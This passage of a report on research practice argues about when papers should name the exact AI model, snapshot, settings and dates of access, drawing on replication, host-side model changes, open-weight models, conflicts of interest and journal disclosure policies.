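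The methods section is a good example of full specification. The researchers reached every model through Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for AI models, between June and August 2026, with the content filter at its minimum setting. The advisers were `gpt-4.1` (version 2025-04-14), `claude-sonnet-4-5` (version 20250929), `DeepSeek-V3.2` (version 1) and `mistral-medium-2505` (version 1). All four ran at temperature 0 with the provider's default system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message). The caregivers ran at temperature 0.7, and each side had at most ten turns. The judge was `gpt-5.4` (version 2026-03-05).

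For the conversations in which GPT-4.1 was the adviser, the table compares the paper's specification with two shorter, hypothetical ones. OpenAI will shut down this snapshot of GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

| What the paper reports | What a replicator can do before the shutdown | What a replicator can do afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "ChatGPT" | Test whatever ChatGPT now offers | The same, without knowing that the original model has gone |
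| "GPT-4.1, July 2026" | Run the right model, but guess the settings and the route | Establish that an exact rerun is impossible, and try a newer model with guessed settings |
| Snapshot, settings, route and dates of access | Run the same snapshot under nearly the same conditions | Try a newer model under the old conditions, so that the model is the main thing that has changed |

Fonseca and colleagues avoided the companies' chat products because they wanted to observe the models without the instructions and moderation that a product adds. Calling the model "ChatGPT" would have been misleading as well as vague, because someone who repeated the study in the ChatGPT app would be testing a different system.

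The model name and month are more helpful, partly by luck, because OpenAI lists only one dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 and the name is enough to identify it. For GPT-4o, the same wording would have left three possible snapshots. Someone replicating the study would still have to guess the temperature, and if the new conversations were wordier, they could not tell whether the settings were the cause.

Even with the full specification, a rerun would not produce the same words. Some variation remains at temperature 0, because a provider processes many users' requests together and the mix of requests slightly affects the calculation. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore propose counting a replication as successful if its results fall within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average. To allow this, the original researchers must have run the task several times and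 reported the spread. Fonseca and colleagues had each adviser talk to each caregiver only once, so their paper reports how much scores varied between caregivers but not how much they would vary if the same conversation were repeated. A replicator who got a somewhat different score for GPT-4.1 would have trouble telling whether anything had changed.

After GPT-4.1 is shut down, researchers can't use its version string to run it again. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. If Luna listened more than it talked, the full specification would make it much easier to attribute the difference to the model. The published transcripts would be even more useful, because anyone could have a new judge, or a panel of clinicians, score the original conversations. The conversations with DeepSeek-V3.2 are easier to repeat than the others, because its weights are public and a research group could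 run the model itself.

An exact rerun is possible only for a short time. The experiment ended in August 2026. Anthropic set 30 November as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own service, and GPT-4.1 follows in mid-January. The dates on Azure may differ, but if they are similar, replicators had three to five months, which is less time than peer review often takes. For most papers about closed models, then, a precise version mainly helps researchers interpret later results that disagree, and only briefly lets them repeat the original.

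### What a version string leaves out

A snapshot fixes only the weights. Routers and safety classifiers surround them, and Michaelov and colleagues add hidden system prompts, web search, stored information about the user and unseen reasoning steps to the list. Small changes in a prompt can alter a model's answers considerably, and most chat products add a prompt that the user never sees. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 when the social network X ran its chatbot, Grok, with a modified system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A researcher who tested Grok on X at the time could have reported the correct model name and still not known why the answers were odd.

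Providers can also change how they run a model, and Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to detect this. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) every hour for more than four months, asking for one token in reply. The log probabilities fluctuate slightly between requests, so the researchers averaged them over 24 requests and compared each average with that of the next 24. They recorded a suspected change only when the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above normal for that endpoint.

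They found 37 suspected changes. None was on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself, which is reassuring for authors who recorded an OpenAI snapshot and accessed it directly from OpenAI. But two were on the four endpoints that Microsoft ran on Azure, and one of these involved GPT-4o. A model with the same name can therefore be stable on one host and change on another, so it helps that Fonseca and colleagues reported using Azure. The hosting companies Lambda and Nebius declined to give details of suspected changes, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

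The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, and the researchers had no confirmed changes to check it against. It also works only where a service returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. Intermediaries of this kind also make it harder to be sure which model was used. Dong and colleagues cite research showing that some services that advertise a leading model may supply another, so an author who used one could unknowingly report the wrong model.

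A version string also does not identify the model's training data. If that data included the questions in a test, a high score may reflect memory more than skill, and knowing the exact snapshot is not enough to tell which.

For readers of an ordinary paper, the more important gap is that the version string doesn't show what the model did. "GPT-4.1, version 2025-04-14" could describe a model that corrected punctuation or one that wrote the whole discussion section, so authors have to explain the task separately. Fonseca and colleagues seem to have considered which details matter for which task. They give exact versions for the models in their experiment, but in their note on preparing the manuscript they say only that LLMs helped with language editing and analysis code. Dong and colleagues, who found few exact versions in other papers, name a product, Claude Code, for help with grammar and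 with reviewing code. Both choices seem reasonable for language editing. For the analysis code, a model name would be somewhat useful, though less than usual because both groups published their code.

### Closed and open-weight models as instruments

Michaelov and colleagues question whether researchers should be using closed models as instruments in the first place. They are concerned with studies that draw conclusions about models, and leave aside help with writing. Their argument rests on three problems:

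- **Versioning.** Researchers need to know that a model with the same label will behave as it did before, and that they can still get access to it.
- **Credit assignment.** A closed service combines a model with prompts, filters and other software, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these produced a given behaviour.
- **Information restriction.** A closed service mostly returns text, while many tests need the probabilities of answers that the model did not give.

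One of their examples illustrates the last problem. A woman on a camping trip has forgotten her pillow, so she fills an old sweater with something instead. A model that understands the physical world should assign "leaves" a higher probability than "water", although neither may be its first choice. A researcher with full access to the probabilities can compare the two directly. Asking a chatbot which word is more sensible tests how well it answers questions about sentences instead.

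How much these problems matter depends on the conclusion a researcher wants to draw. A closed model is adequate for showing that some system can do a task, since one recorded success is enough, and for producing a solution that others can check, such as a mathematical proof. Measuring how well a model performs requires a stable version, because the result should still hold the next time someone uses the model. Comparing two models also requires some way to separate each from the software around it. Studying a model's inner workings requires access to its weights. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models, as companies now offer them, are generally unsuitable for evaluation, comparison and the study of how models work. They would allow referees to reject a paper that uses a closed model for these purposes without addressing the problems.

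That would be too strict as a general rule, because many people take their troubles to commercial models and it is useful to know how those models respond, even if the findings go out of date. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for research on how deployed systems affect people, and for showing that a harmful behaviour exists. Their argument is better as a guide to what a paper may conclude. In the study by Fonseca and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked first and Mistral Medium last. That ranking applies to four models as Azure offered them in the summer of 2026, and it doesn't explain why they differed. Fonseca and colleagues note that architecture, training data and safety policies could all contribute.

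Open-weight models solve much of this problem. A research group can run its own copy of the weights, without hidden instructions or filters. Dong and colleagues did so for their survey of papers. They report the exact revision of Gemma 4 31B, the numerical precision, the version of the software that ran it and a temperature of 0. The work took about 90 hours of processor time on a high-end graphics chip. Anyone with similar hardware should be able to repeat it years from now, if the software still installs.

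There is some evidence that running an open-weight model on one's own computers makes results more stable. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera discuss an experiment in which Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same labelling tasks over several months. The language models' labels varied more between rounds than those of human crowd workers, except for an open-weight Llama model run on the researchers' own computers, whose labels varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera think the comparison favoured the humans, since it compared several different models with a single pool of workers, but they agree that open-weight models are the better choice.

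Open weights help much less when another company runs them. The host may compress a model to save money or change the software that runs it, while keeping the same name. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. This suggests that hosted open-weight models do not resolve the versioning problem, although Michaelov and colleagues write that they do and recommend them to researchers who lack the hardware. Which company hosted an open-weight model can therefore matter as much as the version. Authors who ran the model themselves should say so, since it makes their result considerably easier to repeat.

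Open weights do not reveal a model's training data. Only a few developers also publish the data, including the makers of OLMo and Pythia, two model families built for research. Researchers who need to rule out that a model was trained on the test questions have to choose from this small group and may have to accept weaker performance.

### Judging the likely errors

Readers might also use a model's name to judge what is likely to be wrong with a result, much as they would check the version of a statistics package after learning of a fault in it. Models differ in their mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had several models label political texts, then used the labels in statistical analyses. With three datasets, they found that the choice of measurement could reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Readers are entitled to know which model was used when a result can depend on it to that extent.

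But few readers could infer a model's likely errors from its name. The same researchers stress that performance depends on the task, and that a model with excellent benchmark scores can be poor at a particular kind of labelling. Different models also tend to make errors in different parts of the data, and an overall accuracy score does not show where. A fault in a statistics package affects everyone who runs the same procedure, whereas a model's weakness with, for example, sarcasm in Chilean speeches may be unknown to everyone, including the study's authors.

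Readers learn more about a model's reliability from a comparison with human judgement than from its name. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, used GPT-4.1 mini to decide whether a sentence that cites a model shows that the authors used it or only mentions it. On a sample labelled by people, GPT-4.1 mini found only 58% of the sentences that showed use, and wrongly classified 6% of those that didn't. A reader can tell from these rates that the study undercounts use but seldom records use where there was none. Naming the model is still useful because a sceptical reader can run the same model on a new sample, at least until OpenAI shuts it down on 14 January 2027.

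This argument mostly doesn't apply when a model has only edited the text, because any errors it introduced are in the text, where readers can check them. Readers who suspect that a reference is invented will look it up whichever model the authors used.

### Tracking the use of models across science

Naming models also lets researchers study how science is changing. Trišović followed 62 models through 108,514 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025, and estimated that 22,504 of the sampled papers had used a model in their method. Use of a typical model rises after its release, peaks, and then falls as researchers move to newer ones. A model's lifespan, defined as the time its use stays above half its peak, was 23% shorter with each later year of release. Models released in 2019 took about four years to reach their peak, while those released in 2023 took about eighteen months.

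If models pass out of use this quickly, researchers have little time to learn the weaknesses of any one of them, and anyone who builds a method around a single model will soon have to rebuild it. Dong and colleagues also found that OpenAI's models appear in 95% of the papers that used a closed model from the three companies, another result they could not have obtained from disclosures of "AI" alone. Much of what the field has learned about "language models" may therefore be about one company's products, and a peculiarity of those products could affect thousands of papers at once.

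Recording the exact snapshot would also help editors find the papers that relied on it if the provider discovered a serious fault. Only 14% of mentions give the exact snapshot, so editors would miss most of those papers.

The tracking argument supports naming the model more than recording its version. Trišović needed to know only which model a paper had used, not the settings or dates of access. Where the name appears also matters, because Trišović found papers through their formal citations of the publication that introduced each model, and would have missed a paper that named its model only in the acknowledgements. People who study research software have the same difficulty. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026) cites a manual analysis of 90 biology articles in which only 31% to 43% of software mentions came with a formal citation. Larger studies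 found 16% to 25%.

Van-Lane and colleagues also argue that software should be cited because the people who write it are often junior researchers who need evidence of their influence to get jobs and funding. This reason applies to academic groups that release open-weight models, but OpenAI's engineers do not depend on citations in the same way. Van-Lane and colleagues think generic tools such as text editors usually need no citation, because they do not contribute materially to the result. By the same standard, a model that polished the prose would not need one either.

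Trišović excluded writing help, brainstorming and polishing text from the start. Others can estimate how common AI-assisted writing is without disclosures, by looking for words that models overuse. Trišović mentions one such estimate, by Kobak and colleagues, that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in the medical database PubMed involved an LLM. Such estimates don't show which models were used, but it is hard to think of an important question about grammar correction that depends on that information.

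### Seeing ties to a provider

Finally, a name can expose a conflict of interest. An author who receives money or free computing from a company has a reason to present its model favourably, and readers can only consider this if they know whose model it was. Fonseca and colleagues declare that none of them has a financial or advisory relationship with the providers they evaluated. A reader could check this because the paper names the four models, but the declaration would have meant little if the paper had referred only to "four leading LLMs".

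Naming the models also lets readers spot a possible bias unrelated to the authors' finances. The judge, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as GPT-4.1, one of the four advisers it scored, and a model might favour the style of other models from the same company. Fonseca and colleagues raise this concern themselves. They note that GPT-4.1 came second, behind DeepSeek-V3.2 and level with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they consider this weak evidence against bias and recommend repeating the study with a panel of judges. Readers could not have raised this objection if the paper had said only that "an AI model" scored the conversations, though the company's name would have been enough without the snapshot.

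Using a company's model is, on its own, poor evidence of a tie to that company. Of the papers that use a closed model, 95% use OpenAI's, so most of their authors are presumably just customers. Readers also need to know who paid. Dong and colleagues suggest that future studies examine acknowledgements for grants, computing credits and industry programmes, and compare these with the models the authors chose. An author who tested a model using free credits from its maker should therefore report the credits as well as the model's name. If the author used the model only to correct spelling, the credits could hardly have influenced the findings.

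## Reasons for leaving the model unnamed

In September 2026 De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, wrote about 152 new preprints to their authors, asking them to disclose any use of AI or state that they had used none. Of the 33 who had replied by mid-October, several promised to add a statement. But De Bie reports in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026) that some authors "explicitly refuse to mention the precise LLM model they use". One of them pointed to footnote 3 of an August preprint, which De Bie calls a lengthy statement, but he does not give its reasons.

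The word "precise" suggests that these authors would admit to using an LLM and objected only to identifying it. Several people have published arguments that could support that objection. Most were arguing against something broader, such as using AI at all or having to disclose it, so their arguments do not always apply to naming the model.

### Free advertising

The closest published argument to a refusal to name the model is that naming it gives the company publicity. In *AI companies have hijacked academic norms*, Yates (2026) complains that companies need only release a product and wait, because researchers will name it in the methods and acknowledgements of more and more papers. Yates, an independent researcher who works in music and physics, once submitted a paper without declaring AI use and faced public scrutiny for it. Yates wants researchers to use the tools as much as they safely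 can, but objects to the companies getting the credit in headlines such as "AI discovered" or "AI solved".

The companies want this kind of publicity. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations for the field, notes that public relations campaigns now use mathematics to advertise commercial AI systems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on AI in mathematical discovery, says the companies' motive is to sell a product whose selling point is that people can verify its answers, and that mathematics is the cleanest test of that.

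Still, leaving out the name would do little about the headlines. "AI solved" does not contain a model name, and a journalist could still write it about a paper that thanks an unnamed LLM. A fuller account of what people contributed would help more. A mathematician who blogs as tasmin gives an example in *Mathematicians need to act*. OpenAI's Astra proved that nonsofic groups exist, which settled an important question in group theory from 1999. The proof relied heavily on work by Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, which press write-ups generally played down. A paper can properly credit Thom and Kun whether or not it names Astra.

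Naming a model can also bring its company bad publicity. The study of distressed caregivers named four models that talked more than they listened, and leaving the names out would have been kinder to the four companies. Yates makes a good suggestion that someone count how often "ChatGPT" and "Claude" appear in papers across different fields, but this works only if authors keep naming them.

How much a company gains from being named also depends on where the name appears. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found 51 disclosures, including 19 in the acknowledgements, 15 in a separate section at the end of the article and 14 in the methods. Few people will buy a subscription because of a line in one of these places. An author who dislikes advertising can name the model there and keep it out of the title, the abstract and the press release.

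A paper can name a model without praising it. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026), an essay in favour of mandatory detailed disclosure, has a note listing the tasks for which the author used GPT-5.6 Sol, such as searching for legal precedents and recalling words from their definitions. The note contains no assessment of how well the model did.

### Boycotts and endorsement

Other critics do not want to help the companies at all. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, tasmin argues that mathematicians who use LLMs to prove new theorems directly benefit the companies, financially and politically, and that the harm grows with the importance of the theorem. This leads tasmin to call for a moratorium on using LLMs to prove new theorems, so the objection applies before there is a paper that could name a model.

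An author who has reservations about a company but uses its model anyway might still leave the model unnamed to deny the company publicity. Credit for helping to prove an ordinary lemma is worth almost nothing to the company, but credit for a famous conjecture could be worth far more than the fee for running the model. Unfortunately, these are also the results whose origin other mathematicians most want to know.

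Some of tasmin's own proposals depend on disclosure. One, borrowed from the mathematician Max Weinreich, is that departments should give AI-free papers more weight in promotion decisions. Departments could do that without knowing the name of any model. Another is to work out what leverage mathematicians have over AI companies, and knowing whose models mathematicians rely on would help with that.

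*Why I don't use generative AI*, a blog post by an academic who refuses to write code with LLMs, argues that "disclosure itself signals endorsement". The blogger has noticed that when colleagues mention using LLMs, they make LLMs seem useful, whatever they think of them, and does not want to add to this effect. Naming the model might strengthen the effect by telling readers which product to try. But the blogger also thinks that hiding generated content would deceive readers, and avoids the dilemma by not using LLMs, which is no longer an option for an author who has already used one.

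Such an author could add that naming a model is not recommending it. The blogger doubts that a disclaimer like this changes what readers do, and is probably right. But most of the influence must come from learning that a respected colleague used AI at all, and the name adds only a little. Naming the model could even steer some readers away from the big companies, if the author got good results from an open-weight model.

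### When readers can check the result

Many mathematicians would first object that a proof is right or wrong whoever found it. *The Disclosure Tax* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026) compares the AI model to a computer algebra system. Mathematicians do not report which system they used to check a calculation, unless the calculation is itself the contribution, because readers trust the proof and not the tool.

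The article answers the objection by arguing that people's worry about AI is whether the authors originated the ideas, and that this has little to do with correctness. It recommends a plain acknowledgement when AI helped with typesetting, literature searches or checking a computation, and a more careful sentence when AI shaped the strategy of the proof.

That is a good argument for disclosing AI use, but it doesn't show that authors should name the model. Knowing that part of an idea came from Claude rather than GPT doesn't help a reader judge how much of it was the author's. For a proof that readers can check, the best reason to leave the name out is therefore that it is irrelevant. Kretschmer would presumably include it anyway, on the principle that authors in doubt should give more detail than they strictly need to, which is reasonable when the extra detail is a single word.

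The objection fails once a paper makes a claim about the model as well as the theorem. *Long runs of integers with small prime factors* (2026) credits Claude Fable 5.1 with formulating a stronger lower bound and supplying a proof. The model presented its argument as adapting an idea from a paper the author had given it. To find out whether that paper was necessary, the author ran a second session without it. The model produced a purported proof of a bound of the same order by a different argument, with a constant of 1/300 instead of about 0.15.

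The author takes this as evidence that the model could have found an improvement of about this size without the paper. Readers can check the theorem without knowing which model suggested it. But the second session was a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.1, and its result would mean very little if the author had called the model only "an LLM".

In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled a geometry problem of Erdős. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) notes that the announcement came with an explanation by experts and a record of the model's reasoning, but did not reveal the exact version of the model, the prompt, or any harness (the software that manages a model's work). A Lean version of the proof followed a month later, so the omissions did not leave the result in doubt, but they made it hard for anyone else to learn how to get a result like it.

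### Names that go out of date

Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, suspects that disclosure policies "will age badly", much as a note about spellchecking in a 1990s paper would look silly today. Model names go out of date faster than policies do. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, discloses the use of the GPT series through Microsoft Copilot. New releases came out within months of each other during the work, and the researchers used the latest one each time. The only individual model their statement names is the most recent, GPT 5.6 Sol.

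This seems a sensible way to describe help with typos and formatting. But LLMs also generated some of the experiment code, and readers can't tell whether GPT 5.6 Sol or an earlier model wrote it.

Model names go out of date, but that is a better reason to add the dates of use than to omit the name. A note about spellchecking looks silly because readers never needed to know about it, but a 1990s paper that names its statistics package and version does not, even if nobody can run the package any more. A reader who finds GPT-5.6 Sol named in a paper in 2035 will be able to look up roughly what it could do. If the author left the name out, there may be no way to recover it.

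### Work that passes through many models

A long project may involve a dozen models, and authors have found various ways of naming only some of them, or none.

*Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026), a paper about the limits of a class of algorithms, gives the AI models used as a range, from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-6 Astra. An AI model suggested an early version of the proof technique, which the researchers simplified and extended. The range covers two generations, so a reader who wants to know when models became capable of such suggestions can't tell which model made this one. *Nothing from Something* (2026) lists just the families GPT, Gemini and Claude, which the researchers used only to generate code.

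*The I3322 quantum value is attained spatially but not in finite dimension* (2026) says that its author used LLMs throughout, for finding proofs, writing software and auditing the work, "across multiple model families", but it names none of the models. It explains that the auditing sessions ran separately, with instructions to refute the argument. Lean checks only selected lemmas, so readers have to check the rest of the proof themselves. They would learn more from the account of the auditing than from a list of model names. But two sessions of the same model may well overlook the same mistake, and with the names as well, readers could judge how independent the auditors were.

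Other papers show that authors can name many models without much trouble if the statement follows how the work was organized. *Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)* (Akiyama, 2026) lists the models by stage. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did the initial mathematics, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the first Lean version, and GPT-6 Astra shortened the chain of proofs and prepared the text. Akiyama calls these "workflow-level attributions" and does not claim to know which model supplied which lemma.

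*The unintended consequences of large language models* (2026) reports LLM use person by person. Two researchers discussed proof strategies with ChatGPT 5.4, ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1, another had Claude Fable 5 check the proofs for mistakes, and a fourth used no LLMs. The disclosure takes two sentences, and the researchers did not have to agree on a joint description of their different habits.

The number of models therefore justifies an approximate statement, but hardly an empty one. If authors have to choose, describing the tasks is usually more useful than naming the models. For example, *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), an article about disclosure in scholarship, names no model in its AI statement but says that models helped with translation, language editing and feedback on structure, supplied counterarguments, and looked for hidden assumptions.

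### Keeping responsibility with the author

Su's objection to disclosure, that crediting a tool dilutes a person's own accountability, also bears on naming the tool. In one of Su's examples, a colleague who is asked how many support requests a new feature has received replies that "according to" a named LLM tool there have been 17. Su would rather the colleague took full responsibility for the answer.

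That is good advice for a number that someone can check in a few minutes. But the reply is also useful because it shows that a model did the counting and that perhaps nobody has checked it. An author who had a model label 50,000 documents can check only a sample, and readers need to know what labeled the rest.

Authors can name a model and still be responsible for their paper. In the paper on the bound on prime factors, the author says that the proposition came from Claude Fable 5.1. He takes responsibility for the printed argument, which he checked, but not for the model's output. The blog Computational Complexity describes a more extreme hypothetical case, an AI mathematician that reads papers and occasionally writes its own without prompts. Even then, it counts the person who built the system as the author. If that is right, naming a model in the acknowledgements can hardly shift responsibility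 away from anyone.

The wording can still suggest otherwise. "Claude proved Lemma 4" leaves open whether any person understands the proof, whereas "we obtained the proof of Lemma 4 from Claude and checked it" does not. Su's objection is a reason to prefer the second sentence, which also names the model.

### Anonymity, law and safety

Other reasons for not naming the model are plausible, but nobody seems to have defended them in print, so the discussion below is this report's own analysis.

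Under anonymous review, the name of an unreleased model could reveal who wrote the paper. Very few people outside a company can use its internal models, so a referee who read about one would guess that the authors worked there or had special access. The name of a public model reveals almost nothing about the authors, because millions of people use such models.

Anonymity is fragile even when a paper doesn't name its model. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether two open-weight models with training data from 2023 could infer authorship from small textual signals, without web access. The researchers consider their results conservative, since stronger models may do better. One could conclude that authors should remove every remaining clue, or that removing one more achieves little.

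The problem lasts only as long as the review. Authors can replace the name with "an unreleased model", tell the editor which one it was, and restore the model's name on publication, along with their own.

Someone at the journal or conference should know the model's name from the start, because anonymity can also hide a conflict of interest. Kretschmer served on the programme committee of SODA 2027, an algorithms conference with anonymous submissions, and could not tell who was behind the AI-generated ones. He suspected that some came from AI companies hoping to prove that their models outperform people. One team admitted that their submission was an experiment to see whether a generated paper could get past the referees, and that they would train their model on the referees' comments. De Bie recommends always disclosing financial support from AI companies and priority access to their models,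 and authors could tell an editor about both before review begins.

A legal obstacle might last longer. Companies do not offer their models in every country, and an author who reached one through an intermediary might break a contract, or possibly the law, and would admit it by naming the model. Such an author deserves some sympathy, particularly if colleagues elsewhere use the model freely, but readers still need the name just as much. They may also need a caveat, since some intermediaries supply a different model from the one they advertise. If a study relies on a model's output, it is better to use an open-weight model from the beginning.

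Safety could be a reason to delay naming a model. Researchers who find a way to get dangerous instructions out of a model might withhold its name so that readers can't repeat the method. People who find faults in ordinary software often tell the maker first and publish after a repair, and the same practice would work for AI models. Permanent secrecy would mostly protect the company, because its customers would never learn that their model had the fault.

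Sometimes AI companies press evaluators to withhold details. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they worry about trade secrets. An evaluator whose contract forbids naming a model should at least tell readers that the contract is the reason.

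### Which objections survive

The table sorts the objections by what they really tell against. The three marked "hypothetical" have no known defender in print.

| Objection | What it tells against | What would meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free advertising | Prominence and praise | A plain name in the methods or at the end |
| Boycott | Using the model | Not using it |
| Endorsement | Disclosure, and to a lesser extent the name | A note that the name is not a recommendation |
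| Irrelevance | The name, if readers can check the result | Leaving it out, or putting it in a supplement |
| Staleness | A name without a date | Dates of use |
| Many models | A single name | Names by stage or by co-author |
| Diluted responsibility | Wording that gives the model credit | Sentences about what the authors did and checked |
| Anonymity (hypothetical) | An unreleased model's name during review | Telling the editor, and publishing the name later |
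| Legal risk (hypothetical) | A public name | Telling the editor, or using another model |
| Safety (hypothetical) | An immediate public name | A delay until the company has repaired the fault |

The only reason that supports leaving a model unnamed permanently is that its identity is irrelevant to the result. This reason depends on readers being able to check the result themselves, and they usually can't when the model produced the evidence.

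*PriorProof* (2026) tries to measure how novel a proof's technique was at a given time. For comparison, the researchers collected 400 judgments on 100 presentations of proofs from two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. They did not record snapshots, dates or a temperature. When they repeated the best of the four set-ups, its judgments differed from the earlier ones on 17 of the 100 presentations. They therefore warn readers against treating the comparison as exactly reproducible.

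No proof checker can determine whether a technique is novel, so a reader can't verify the answer without relying on the models. The researchers could vouch that they collected the judgments properly, but not that each judgment was correct. GPT-5-mini also wrote the proof descriptions that both the human and model judges read, so its tendencies may have influenced the human judgments too. A reader could not have noticed this if the paper had referred only to "language models". Naming the models let readers criticize the study to some extent, even without the snapshots, and denying OpenAI some publicity would have been a poor reason to omit the names.

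Sceptics of disclosure tend to accept this exception. Turner agrees with the editor of the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, who does not require AI disclosures but still wants the methods to describe any AI used to conduct the research. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* proposes that authors declare whether they used AI not at all, only for copyediting, or substantively, and that they describe any substantive use. They would give more detail, including records of prompts where appropriate, only if AI helped with tasks such as collecting or analysing data.

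### Naming the model somewhere else

An author who accepts that readers may need the model's name can put it in a supplement rather than the main text. This addresses most of the worry about advertising, but it makes the name harder to find for people who study how researchers use models. A supplement also has room for much more detail. *Medvedev logic is undecidable* (2026) links to a personal website with all the prompts, the documents the model produced along the way, and Claude Opus 5's Lean verification of the main argument. Personal websites often disappear when their owners move, so a permanent archive would be safer.

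Telling only the editor which model was used suits an author whose reason for not naming it publicly is temporary or confidential. The editor can check for conflicts of interest and keep the name in case a problem comes to light. But this doesn't help readers who want to repeat a measurement, unless the journal lets them ask for the information, as Aldawsari proposes. When evidence came from a model, keeping its name confidential is therefore acceptable only during review.

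Authors could also openly decline to name a model. Van-Lane and colleagues describe a voluntary form with a separate block for each model, and warn that authors required to give information they cannot obtain could ignore the form or invent an answer. Authors who object to naming a model might likewise type "ChatGPT" in a compulsory box. A form that let them write "we used an LLM to find the proof of Lemma 3 and prefer not to name it", with a reason, would produce fewer false answers. Referees could accept such an answer for a lemma they can check, and ask for the name if the model had supplied the data.

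## What journals, publishers and conferences require

Authors can leave a model unnamed only if the venue allows it. Most journals now ask whether authors used AI, but the details they want about the model vary widely. One journal accepts a product name, while another in the same field may want the version, the prompts and the code.

Bodies such as ICMJE and COPE recommend rules to journals in general, publishers write policies for their titles, and some journals write their own. Many of these rules changed in 2026, so an author who goes by what they remember from an earlier submission may well get them wrong.

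### How many journals ask

*Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited the 100 highest-ranked journals on hormones and metabolism. Two investigators independently read each journal's instructions for authors between November 2024 and July 2025. Where they found no AI policy, they emailed the editors once a week for three weeks to ask about one.

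Of the 100 journals, 84 mentioned AI, and 79 of those required authors to disclose its use at submission. None allowed an AI tool to be an author. The journals agreed less about what authors may do with AI. For "manuscript writing", 64 allowed it and only one prohibited it, but for "content generation", 38 prohibited it and 22 allowed it. The others did not state a position. Using a model to draft a paragraph could fall under either term, so authors have to guess which rule applies.

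The 79 journals probably represent far fewer separate decisions, because Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley published 59 of the 100 and many journals apply their publisher's rules. Chen and colleagues also finished reading before the 2026 revisions. More importantly for naming, they did not count how many journals ask authors to identify the model. Their audit shows that journals in this field normally require disclosure, but it does not show what a sufficient disclosure must contain.

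### Rules that ask only for the tool

The general codes require very little. In a February 2023 statement that journals still rely on, COPE asked authors to disclose which tool they used and how. *Generative AI Policy*, a Ukrainian journal's page, reproduces the statement, including the instruction to put the disclosure in the methods section or a similar place.

ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). Under *V. Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors, referees and editors should disclose "which tool was used, and for what purpose". *A. Use of AI by Authors* adds that journals should ask at submission whether authors used AI to produce the work. Authors who did should describe how they used it in both the cover letter and the appropriate part of the paper. Editors may treat a failure to disclose as misconduct in some circumstances.

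An author could therefore get into serious trouble for hiding the use of AI, but not for writing "ChatGPT" without naming the model. The word "tool" suits a general code because it covers chatbots, image generators and future systems. But it also allows authors to name only the product, which identifies very little when ChatGPT offers models from two generations. That is enough detail for help with writing, but a poor minimum for a clinical study in which a model classified the patients' notes. ICMJE lets journals decide whether to ask for more.

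PLOS, a non-profit publisher of open-access journals, also requires authors to name the AI tools they used, describe how they used them, and explain how they evaluated the validity of the outputs. Under the policy, quoted in Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines* as it stood in April 2026, this information goes in a dedicated part of the methods section, or in the acknowledgements if the article has no methods section. Manusights, a company that advises authors, describes the rule at *PLOS Medicine* in much the same way and adds that authors should specify which parts of the work the AI affected. Neither description includes a requirement to give the tool's version.

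PLOS's *Research integrity and publication ethics* explains that in 2026 the publisher brought together its AI rules for authors, editors and reviewers, added answers to common questions, and clarified what authors must disclose. Routledge (2026) set out the changes on 2 December in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*, writing on behalf of the journal's staff editors to give authors, reviewers and readers more context on AI use and disclosure.

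For a journal, asking authors how they checked a model's output is usually more helpful than asking which version they used. Trišović's readers, for example, learned more from the error rates of GPT-4.1 mini than from its name. But asking for both works best, because an error rate measured on one model may not apply to the next.

A day after the *PLOS Medicine* editorial, *PLOS Biology* published *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026), which criticizes disclosure rules in general because a disclosure can reveal the use of AI without revealing which of the researchers' decisions it influenced. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work, so that others can check those decisions. This is a weakness of rules about tools. If a model's output led researchers to study one protein and not another, they could truthfully name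 the model and describe every analysis it ran without telling readers about its largest influence on the paper.

### Rules that ask for a version

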